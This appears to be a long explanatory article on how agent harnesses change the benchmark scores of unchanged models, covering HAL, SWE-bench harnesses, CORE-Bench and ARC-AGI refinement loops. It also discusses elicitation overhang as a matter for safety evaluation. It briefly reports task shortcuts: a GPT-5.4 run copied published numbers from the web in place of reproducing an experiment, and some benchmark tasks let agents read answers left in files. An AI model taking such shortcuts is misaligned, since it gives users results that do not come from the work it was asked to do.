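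The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree search, because GPT-3.5 had 80 times its usual compute while GPT-4 had a basic prompt. Using more compute can produce a large gain by itself, as the survey's figures for DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode show. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outscored a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The extra samples produced a gain above 100 without any new technique.

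### Where the unit breaks down

Davidson and colleagues relied on results from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments of their own. Those papers' authors had an incentive to choose benchmarks that favored their technique. Many of the gains are also narrow. A calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, so a technique with a gain of 5 on one benchmark improves a model less overall than training it with five times the compute.

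These estimates can be unreliable, as the one for step-by-step reasoning shows. The gain above 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. Extra compute therefore raised scores less than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, though the benchmarks also included fewer mathematical and symbolic tasks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05, even though step-by-step reasoning had raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

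A very high gain may only mean that training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. The problem is worse in many agent tasks, because a model without a harness can't browse the web or run code. It scores zero however much training it has had, so C' doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent harnesses instead. Measuring scaffolding overhang also requires this comparison, with the best harness at release replacing the bare model in steps 1 and 3.

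Davidson and colleagues could not say how the gains combine. If two techniques with gains of 10 and 20 worked independently, their combined gain would be 200, but the researchers expected it to be much smaller and had little data to test this. In one of the few sequences they found, from AlphaCode, adding six techniques one after another raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, though three of the six lowered it slightly when added. The combined gain matters to SaferAI's later forecast, which builds on compute-equivalent gains, and to developers deciding how large a safety buffer to leave for improvements after release.

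### Accuracy against cost

Money is easier to measure than training compute, because every call to a model has a price. The largest collection of cost data is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which also records accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 21,730 runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. On many of the benchmarks, HAL runs the same model in a specialist harness, written for that benchmark, and in a generalist harness, where the model takes every action by writing Python code.

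In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL's results for 18 models. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their direction. They plotted accuracy against cost and drew a frontier for each harness, a line through the runs that gave the best accuracy for the money. They put accuracy a on the scale ln(a/(1 − a)), so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. The horizontal distance between two frontiers shows how much cheaper one harness is at equal accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialist harness cost about a hundredth as much as the generalist one.

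They converted this saving into time by comparing it with the general fall in prices. By their estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so

```
years = log(saving) / log(yearly fall in price)
      = log(100) / log(10)
      = 2
```

On this scale, a tenfold saving equals one year and a twofold saving equals less than four months. The two-year figure measures price, so it does not mean that an old model in a good harness can do everything that models released two years later can.

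HAL's tables show how much a change of harness saves when the model stays the same. The runs below are from *ScienceAgentBench*, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks taken from scientific papers.

| Model | Generalist harness | Specialist harness | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.80% for $31.08 | 33.33% for $11.69 | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.86% for $68.95 | 24.51% for $7.42 | 9 times |
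| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 19.61% for $77.32 | 27.45% for $3.95 | 20 times |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.98% for $55.73 | 15.69% for $2.09 | 27 times |

Accuracy rose in every case, so the saving at equal accuracy would be larger still. These savings are large, but comparing frontiers can make them look even larger because the frontiers include different models. The cheapest run on the specialist frontier, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 12.75% for $0.19. The cheapest generalist run that scored at least as high used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost $48.28, about 250 times as much. Part of that difference comes from the price of the model, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the cheapest models available and HAL has no run of it in the generalist harness on this benchmark.

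On *SciCode*, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, the most expensive harness cost 95 times as much to run as the cheapest with the same model, o4-mini at low effort. The *Scicode Zero Shot Agent* scored 9.23% for $1.74, the *Scicode Tool Calling Agent* scored 4.62% for $46.30, and a third harness scored 6.15% for $165.90. The cheapest harness was also the simplest, so the saving came from leaving parts out and is better evidence of waste in the most expensive harness than of ingenuity in the cheapest. The accuracy figures are weak evidence, since they correspond to six, three and four problems solved in single runs.

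### Harnesses, models and the choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues also report that harnesses explain more of the variation in their data than models do. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the harness then improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. They had to include the benchmark first because most harnesses run on only one benchmark, so an easy benchmark would otherwise have made its harness look good.

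This ranking applies to the particular models and harnesses on HAL. Adding one very bad harness to the sample would increase the share that harnesses explain. The ranking also depends on holding cost fixed, which gives a more expensive model no credit for extra accuracy in line with its price. The finding supports caution about price comparisons more than it supports the claim that the harness generally matters more than the model.

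The effect of a harness also varies from model to model. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% in the *CORE-Agent* harness and 77.78% in a harness built on *Claude Code*, at about half the cost. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in the *Claude Code* harness, scoring 42.22% compared with 51.11% in *CORE-Agent*. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning, a model's rank in one harness only weakly predicts its rank in the other. Gundlach and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.17 between the two rankings, where 1 means they agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. A given pair of models therefore had only a (1 + 0.17)/2 ≈ 58% chance of keeping the same order.

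Most of these gains are measured against HAL's generalist harness, and a weak baseline makes any alternative look good. In an extreme case from HAL's results, *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)* scored 44% on a short version of SWE-Bench Verified in a specialist harness but only 2% in the generalist one. The 42-point difference could mean that the specialist harness is very good or that the generalist one barely worked with this model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of baseline, and that many harnesses would have looked far better against one without tools.

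They also had too little data over time to measure how fast harnesses improve. Their figures compare harnesses with one another and don't measure overhang. For example, Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025, nine months before it released Opus 4.5, so much of that model's 36-point improvement is probably an elicitation gap that a tester could have closed at release.

### What a report of a harness gain has to state

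*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared five models in three harnesses on the same questions, with three attempts at each and hypotheses registered in advance. Changing only the harness moved the accuracy of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by as much as 28 points on the harder of two levels.

The weights have to be the same in both runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a model name without notice, and that resellers may supply versions compressed to different degrees. A report should therefore give the exact version, the provider and the dates of the runs. If the model is open-weight, the tester can keep a copy of the weights.

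The comparison should also use the same tasks and grading for both harnesses. On *CORE-Bench Hard*, correcting grading errors by hand raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code from 77.78% to 95.5%. Comparing that corrected score with an uncorrected one would add almost 18 points to the apparent gain. Reports should also include the number of tasks and runs. On SciCode, a single problem is worth 1.5 points, and HAL ran most combinations only once.

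Reports should give spending in tokens as well as dollars, because prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which made every harness that used it look five times cheaper. Dollar figures may also omit discounts. HAL's costs leave out the lower price that providers charge for text the model has recently processed, even though an agent loop resends the same history every round. Reports should also give both cost and accuracy, because the two can favor different harnesses. In 24 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and the short SWE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues found that the generalist harness was cheaper in 20 and specialist harnesses were more accurate in 20.

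The report should name the baseline harness and explain the choice. If the claim is about overhang, the tester should put as much effort into adapting the older harness to the model as into adapting the new one.

Finally, the report should include results on tasks that the harness's author never saw. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialist harnesses may suit their benchmarks too closely to work elsewhere. HAL had a worse problem with TAU-bench Airline, a customer service benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 16% on it in the generalist harness and 56% in the specialist one, an apparent gain of 40 points. Kapoor and colleagues later found that the specialist harness's worked examples included tasks from the benchmark, and they dropped that harness from their analysis.

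## Coding agents: the scores of unchanged models as harnesses improved

HAL's data compare harnesses at roughly one point in time, but in programming, researchers have been testing new harnesses on the same benchmark, SWE-bench, since 2023. Several of these harnesses used the same OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so their results show how far a score can rise when only the harness changes.

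### SWE-bench and its subsets

Each SWE-bench task comes from a repair that programmers have already made. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each repair and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

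The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it was before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It must write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs the hidden tests that came with the original repair, and others (a median of 51) that check whether existing functions still work. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The original repairs changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is finding the right lines.

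Because the full set is expensive to run, most researchers use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes. Xia, Deng and colleagues checked it by hand for the *Agentless* paper discussed below and found that 10% of the issues lacked information needed to solve them and 4.3% contained the exact patch. OpenAI announced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). Human reviewers checked that each task had a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it.

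Scores on different subsets of SWE-bench aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 Turbo with the SWE-agent harness scored 12.47% on the full set, 18.00% on Lite and 22.40% on Verified. Plotting these scores as one trend would show a rise of almost 10 percentage points, although neither the model nor the harness had changed.

### From retrieval to SWE-agent

The harness in the original SWE-bench tests called the model once per issue. A search program ranked the repository's files by the words they shared with the issue, the harness put as many of them as would fit into the prompt, and the model replied with a patch. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the full set and 2.67% of Lite this way. Claude 2, the best model in the first round of tests, solved 1.96% of the full set.

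The search was often at fault. In almost half of the tasks, it found none of the files that needed editing when limited to 27,000 tokens of code. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%. But when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, cut down to the lines around the correct edit, GPT-4 still solved only 3.4% of the tasks. It had to answer in one go, so it couldn't run the code, see an error and try again.

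*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) on SWE-bench Lite with three harnesses. The model scored 2.67% with retrieval, 11.00% in a loop with an ordinary command line, and 18.00% when the loop also had an interface designed for a model. The average cost of a solved task was $0.13, $1.46 and $1.67 respectively. The loop therefore added about 8 points at eleven times the cost per solved task, and the interface added another 7 points for about 14% more.

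The interface mostly controls how much text reaches the model. A person at a command line can skip irrelevant output, but everything the harness returns takes up space in the model's history. SWE-agent's search command lists at most 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and suggests a narrower query. The file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, and a syntax checker rejects edits that introduce errors. The harness also collapses all but the last five tool results to one line each.

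Yang and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time. Without the edit command, the score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. It fell to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files, and to 15.0% when the harness kept the full history. With a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, like those in human programmers' editors, the score was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no special search tool. GPT-4 Turbo tended to look at every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. With 300 tasks, a difference of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but one of 6 or 8 is less likely to be.

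The interface also helped Claude 3 Opus, whose score on the full set rose from 3.79% with retrieval to 10.46% with the interface, even though it had been designed by watching GPT-4 Turbo work on separate practice tasks. This suggests that the interface removed general obstacles, rather than ones specific to GPT-4 Turbo, and let both models use abilities they already had.

### AutoCodeRover's search by program structure

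At about the same time, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) built AutoCodeRover, a harness that treats a repository as a structure of classes and methods instead of a collection of text files. The model picks out names from the issue and looks them up. If it requests a class, the harness returns only an outline, and the model can then choose methods to read in full. After each round, the harness prompts the model to judge whether it has seen enough to locate the bug. A second agent then has up to three tries to write a valid patch.

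With gpt-4-0125-preview, a slightly later version of GPT-4 Turbo, AutoCodeRover solved 19.00% of Lite and 12.42% of the full set. These scores are almost the same as SWE-agent's, but AutoCodeRover cost an average of $0.43 per Lite task, compared with $2.51 for SWE-agent. AutoCodeRover solved 26 Lite tasks that SWE-agent missed and missed 23 that SWE-agent solved. Together they solved 80 of the 300, or 27%. Some of AutoCodeRover's failures happened because the model called search functions that the harness did not have, such as one for finding a file by name, and sometimes never recovered from the error message.

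Zhang and colleagues also ran every task three times. At least one run succeeded on 78 tasks (26.00% of Lite), but identifying the successful run required the hidden tests, which a user with a new bug doesn't have. The researchers read the patches for those 78 tasks and judged that only 51 had a correct one. For the other 27, the patches that passed the tests didn't do what the original programmers intended. SWE-bench scores from this period therefore probably overstate how many bugs the agents fixed, though the rise from 2.67% to 19% is far too large for this to explain.

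### Agentless and its fixed sequence

SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover both let the model choose what to look at next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed that choice. Their harness takes every task through the same steps:

```
1. Locate:    file names → likely files → classes and functions → lines to edit
              (repeat the last step to get 4 sets of lines)
2. Repair:    write 10 patches for each set, 40 in total
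3. Validate:  write a test that reproduces the bug
              run the project's own tests and the new test on the patches
              submit the most common patch among those that do best
```

The model narrows its search in stages, getting only a tree of file names first, then outlines of the likely files, then the code of a few functions. Showing whole files instead of outlines made that step about seven times as expensive, and the selection still included the correct location in only 54% of tasks, down from 58%.

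Agentless solved 32.00% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o (version gpt-4o-2024-05-13), while SWE-agent solved 18.33% with GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless solved 38.8% and SWE-agent solved 23.2%. The table includes these results and the earlier ones, but only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Harness | Model | Full set | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one answer | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% | – |
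| Command line only | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 11.00% | – |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% | 22.40% |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo (later version) | 12.42% | 19.00% | – |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | – | 18.33% | 23.20% |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | – | 32.00% | 38.80% |

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why a simple design could outperform an agent. An agent may take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Models at the time were poor at noticing their mistakes and at ignoring misleading information. Each extra tool was also another thing the model could misuse. Agentless has only a few steps, and because it writes 40 patches separately, a mistake in one doesn't spread to the others.

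The tests also raised the score. When the harness chose a patch by majority vote alone, it solved 25.67% of Lite. Adding the project's existing tests raised this to 27.00%, and adding the newly written test raised it to 32.00%. The new tests were often unreliable. GPT-4o produced one that detected the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of these also showed the bug as fixed once the original programmers' repair was applied. At least one of the 40 patches was correct on 42.0% of tasks, so a perfect checker would have added 10 points. Even the version without any tests beat SWE-agent, so the fixed sequence must have helped independently of the tests. Extra spending can't explain the difference, because Agentless cost $0.70 per task and SWE-agent cost $2.53.

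On issues that gave no clue to where the bug was, commercial agents that could search freely did better than the fixed sequence. People had also worked out that sequence in advance, so some of the gain is ability that the harness supplied. GPT-4o had to find a location and write a patch, but it didn't have to decide how to approach the repair.

Developers also ran GPT-4o on Lite with other harnesses in the same period. Moatless, an open-source agent, scored 24.67% at $0.14 per task, and a second version of AutoCodeRover scored 30.67%. MentatBot, a commercial product, scored 38.00%, but its developers released only the patches, so outsiders can't check how the agent produced them. GPT-4o's score ranged from 18% to 38% depending on the harness.

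This is about as close as the historical record comes to measuring overhang directly. SWE-agent was already public when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Agentless came out later that year. If SWE-agent was the best harness available at release, GPT-4o had an overhang of at least 15.6 points on Verified. The true figure may be smaller, because Yang and colleagues had tuned SWE-agent for GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusting it for GPT-4o might have raised the score immediately. With SWE-agent, GPT-4o scored 23.20% on Verified, barely above GPT-4 Turbo's 22.40%, which suggests that the harness was limiting its score.

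### A harness of a hundred lines

By 2025, developers were training models specifically to work as coding agents, and the SWE-agent team tried to find out how much of its harness was still necessary. Its new program, mini-SWE-agent, has a core loop of about 100 lines. Its only tool is the command line, and it doesn't use models' special format for tool calls (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). Instead, the model writes a command in its answer, and the harness extracts and runs it.

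In July 2025, SWE-bench listed Claude Sonnet 4 at 65% on Verified in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in its own harness, which it never released. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% in mini-SWE-agent, according to the notes for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The SWE-bench leaderboard now has a separate section in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that the scores compare models rather than harnesses.

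With only a command line, GPT-4 Turbo reached about three-fifths of the score it got in SWE-agent. Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent reached more than nine-tenths of the score Anthropic reported. The subsets and harnesses differ, so this comparison is rough, but the change is large. The most likely explanation is training. A model that has practised on thousands of repositories has learned to print only part of a file and to check its edits, so it has less need for a harness that enforces these habits.

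A larger harness still works better for some models and tasks. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 23 points lower on Verified when it had only the command line, and Hu and colleagues raised scores on ProgramBench by 6 to 7 points by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some models in HAL's data did worse in SWE-agent than in the generalist harness, which suggests that an interface built around the weaknesses of one generation of models can hinder another.

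Organisations that test models also change their own harnesses. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it now labels the benchmark as flawed. The upgrade alone may make a model tested after it look stronger than one tested before.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

The small harness did well on SWE-bench, but a few months later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, up from 42% in CORE-Agent, one of the largest gains on record for a recent model. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data of a published paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. HAL's researchers had built CORE-Agent to run every model under the same conditions. After they published the lower score in late 2025, Nicholas Carlini told them the model did much better in Claude Code. They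 checked the result for three days and confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post dated 3 December.

They also compared the two harnesses with older models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.1 in the CORE-Agent harness. Anyone tracking progress only in that harness would have concluded that Anthropic's models were not improving at this kind of work.

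Carlini had also found errors in the grading. The researchers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the expected spread of results. If the code gave the same result every time, the spread was zero, so the grader rejected correct answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable interpretation. The researchers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one whose dataset was no longer online, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. Nobody had noticed these errors because when the benchmark was new, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough for the grading to matter.

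The HAL researchers weren't sure why the harness made such a difference. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, now hindered a stronger one. Either explanation would be a problem for independent developers, who can't train a model to suit their harness and have to revise the harness whenever the model changes.

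### The same tasks with corrected grading

A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes both explanations less convincing. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file left in the repository. They corrected or removed these tasks, added ten new ones, and ran three models on the resulting 39.

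| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode (open source) | Model developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent shrank from 36 points on the old benchmark to less than 8, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent was three tasks ahead. If tuning for Claude Code or overly detailed instructions had caused the original gap, Opus 4.6 should have shown a similar one. The faulty tasks and shortcuts may have favoured Claude Code in the first comparison, but Nadgir and colleagues did not test this, and the amount of reasoning they allowed also varied between harnesses. The 36-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much Claude Code helps Opus 4.5 to reproduce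 papers.

GPT-5.4 now has the large gap between harnesses. It scored 44 points higher in Codex CLI than in CORE-Agent, at medium reasoning effort in both. In one harness, Opus 4.6 solved every task while GPT-5.4 solved only half of them.

### How a harness changes the way a model works

Nadgir and colleagues went through the records of these runs to see what the models had done differently. Opus 4.5 had the same score in CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but of the 39 tasks, it solved six only in CORE-Agent and another six only in OpenCode. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the three harnesses, so a user who picked the right harness for each task would have scored 100% with either model.

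Harnesses also changed how agents got their answers. Many questions concern a figure in the paper, and an agent can either compute the value from the program's text output or produce the figure as an image and read the value from it. Opus 4.5 read images in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 did so in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Answers read from images were correct 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only 47% of the time when the agent turned to an image because it had abandoned the original code.

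The harnesses also differed in how their agents dealt with broken code. An agent could find the cause of an error and make a small fix, or give up on the paper's code and write its own version. Agents in Codex CLI made small fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Small fixes led to a correct answer 95% of the time and rewrites 68% of the time. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where different runs had tried both methods, so a tendency to rewrite code on harder tasks doesn't fully explain it.

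One task shows how a harness fault can affect one model more than another. The agent had to rerun a classification program, but in CORE-Agent the links to the data pointed to a folder from a different run. GPT-5.4 left the links as they were, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the faulty links and got the right answer. In Codex CLI, where the links worked, GPT-5.4 solved the task too. Its failure in CORE-Agent is therefore weak evidence of whether it could reproduce the paper, and correcting the links would probably have raised its score without improving the harness's design.

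### Thirty-five releases of one harness

These comparisons are between harnesses by different developers, but most users stay with one harness and let it update itself, often without noticing. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested whether such updates help. They ran 35 consecutive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They hosted the model on their own server so that nobody could change the weights during the study. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt.

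The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% across releases, averaging 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. The best score came from one of the earliest releases, v0.0.14. The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task on average, and the latest used about 668,000, more than 70% above that. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each run had grown by about 8%, and the model took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole history on every turn, so the two increases compound.

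Some of the variation in scores is chance. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the two runs of a task agreed 87.7% of the time, and this figure is enough for a rough estimate. If a task has a probability p of success, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so

```
average of 2p(1 − p) over tasks = 0.123
average of p(1 − p)             = 0.0615
standard error of one release's score (100 runs)
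    = √(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points
```

If all 35 releases had been equally good, the highest and lowest scores would still typically have been about 10 points apart by chance. The actual difference was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but a change of 3 or 4 points from one release to the next is only weak evidence of a real difference. Fifty tasks may also be too few to detect a small upward trend.

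The changes in token use are much clearer. v0.1.5, released one day after v0.1.4, used 52% more tokens, though both versions solved 26% of the tasks. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Between v0.2.3 and v0.3.0, token use more than doubled while the score rose from 26% to 33%. That update added a new input and output format and support for more languages, neither of which has much to do with fixing Python bugs.

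Across the releases, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that those with more new features tended to have higher scores and costs. Changes to context management, or to the code that passes text to and from the model, were most often associated with lower scores. These are correlations among 35 releases, so they can suggest where to look for faults but don't prove what caused them.

The ten-minute limit may have worked against the later releases, which took more turns and so were more likely to run out of time. The study also used only one fairly small model, and the developers may have been adapting Qwen Code to newer ones. Still, it shows that a harness can be under constant development for months without improving an unchanged model's performance. Users can go back to an older release after a bad update, but they would have to know which one worked best, and most coding agents install or recommend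 the newest.

Developers often can't tell either. Every update that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined in detail had passed the project's automated tests, but those tests check whether the program runs correctly, not how well the agent works. Qwen Code released about ten versions a week, including test versions. Running the study's 50 tasks twice on each version would take 1,000 agent runs a week and still leave an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in every score.

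## Abstract reasoning puzzles: the ARC-AGI results

Repairing a Python project takes both reasoning and knowledge of Python, and a coding harness can supply some of either. The ARC-AGI benchmarks require less knowledge, because their coloured-grid puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and simple physics. Even so, changing the harness has moved scores more on these puzzles than on the coding benchmarks. The results have also led to a dispute between OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, about which harness a fair test should use.

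### The three benchmarks

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format, but its rules take more steps to apply. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third benchmark.

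ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. ARC Prize tested every game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two people completed.

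The score depends on how many actions the player takes as well as on how many levels it completes:

```
score for a completed level = (human actions / AI actions)²    (at most 115%)
```

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished that level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. Because the scoring squares the ratio of human to model actions, a harness that saves actions can multiply a model's score without helping it complete more levels.

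All three benchmarks have public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks and adapt a harness to them, and a model's training data may include them. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models. The companies agree not to keep the tasks, though some could leak. A third, fully private set is for a competition in which entries run without internet access and build on small open models. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

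### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

For years, language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1. The best entries used brute-force search through possible programs, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). When prompted for an answer, GPT-4o solved 9% of the public puzzles and 5% of the semi-private ones.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the two approaches. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes a harness that has the model write programs instead of answers:

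```
1. Show GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text,
   with handwritten examples of careful reasoning.
2. Collect about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt at the rule.
3. Run every program on the puzzle's own example pairs.
4. Take the 12 programs that come closest. Show GPT-4o what each
   got wrong, and collect about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. Let the programs that reproduce every example vote on the
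   output for the new grid, and submit the top three answers.
```

The examples in each puzzle serve as a reliable checker, because a wrong program will rarely reproduce all of them.

Greenblatt scored 50% on 100 public puzzles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. ARC Prize then ran a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle, as it reports in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This version solved 42% of the public puzzles and 43% of the semi-private ones, where it beat plain GPT-4o by 38 points. The similar scores are good evidence that the harness did not depend on prior exposure to the public puzzles. In the same round of tests, described in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the brute-force program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public puzzles but only 17% on the semi-private ones.

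ARC Prize limited spending on a submission to $10,000, or at most $25 for each of the 400 public puzzles. For each puzzle, the model gave one answer in the plain test and wrote 2,048 programs in Greenblatt's harness, so the plain test must have cost far less. In the comments on the post, Greenblatt estimated that development took about $40,000 and six days of work, which made it more expensive than either test.

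Greenblatt also measured what each part of the harness added. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, it solved 25% of the puzzles using the first version of the prompt and 30% using the best. Doubling the number of programs added about 3 points each time. Using all the prompt versions together, with about 5,000 programs, raised the score to 37%, and the correction step raised it to 50%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without corrections would have taken 100,000 programs with the best prompt or 1.5 million with the first. By that estimate, improving the prompt and adding corrections had the same effect as generating nearly 200 times as many programs.

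Some readers objected that a person had done part of the thinking by looking at the benchmark and devising a strategy for it. Greenblatt partly agreed, but replied that much of the work had gone into making the grids easier for GPT-4o to see. The model often misread colours even in images of 8 by 8 cells, so the harness listed the position of every coloured shape in text. This list helps the model read the grid, while the handwritten reasoning examples arguably teach it something. Neither contains the rule for any test puzzle, so GPT-4o had to find those rules itself.

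Jeremy Berman built on Greenblatt's method with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His harness reached 53.6%, as he reports in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. By itself, the model scored 21% on the public puzzles and 14% on the semi-private ones.

### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2

By late 2025, models trained to reason before answering were solving a fair share of ARC-AGI-2 tasks without any special harness. Developers could still improve on those results by adding a refinement loop, which generates a candidate solution, tests it on the example pairs and uses the result to produce a better one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls these loops the defining theme of work in 2025.

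The best verified refinement loop came from the company Poetiq. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% within weeks of the model's release. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize did not publish a test of plain Gemini 3 Pro at the same $31 per puzzle, for instance with many separate attempts and a vote, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the loop's design and how much from the extra computation.

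Poetiq also reported that the loop worked about as well with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per puzzle. Without the loop, that model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The gain therefore did not depend on one particular model, though ARC Prize noted that refinement harnesses at the time were specific to one kind of task.

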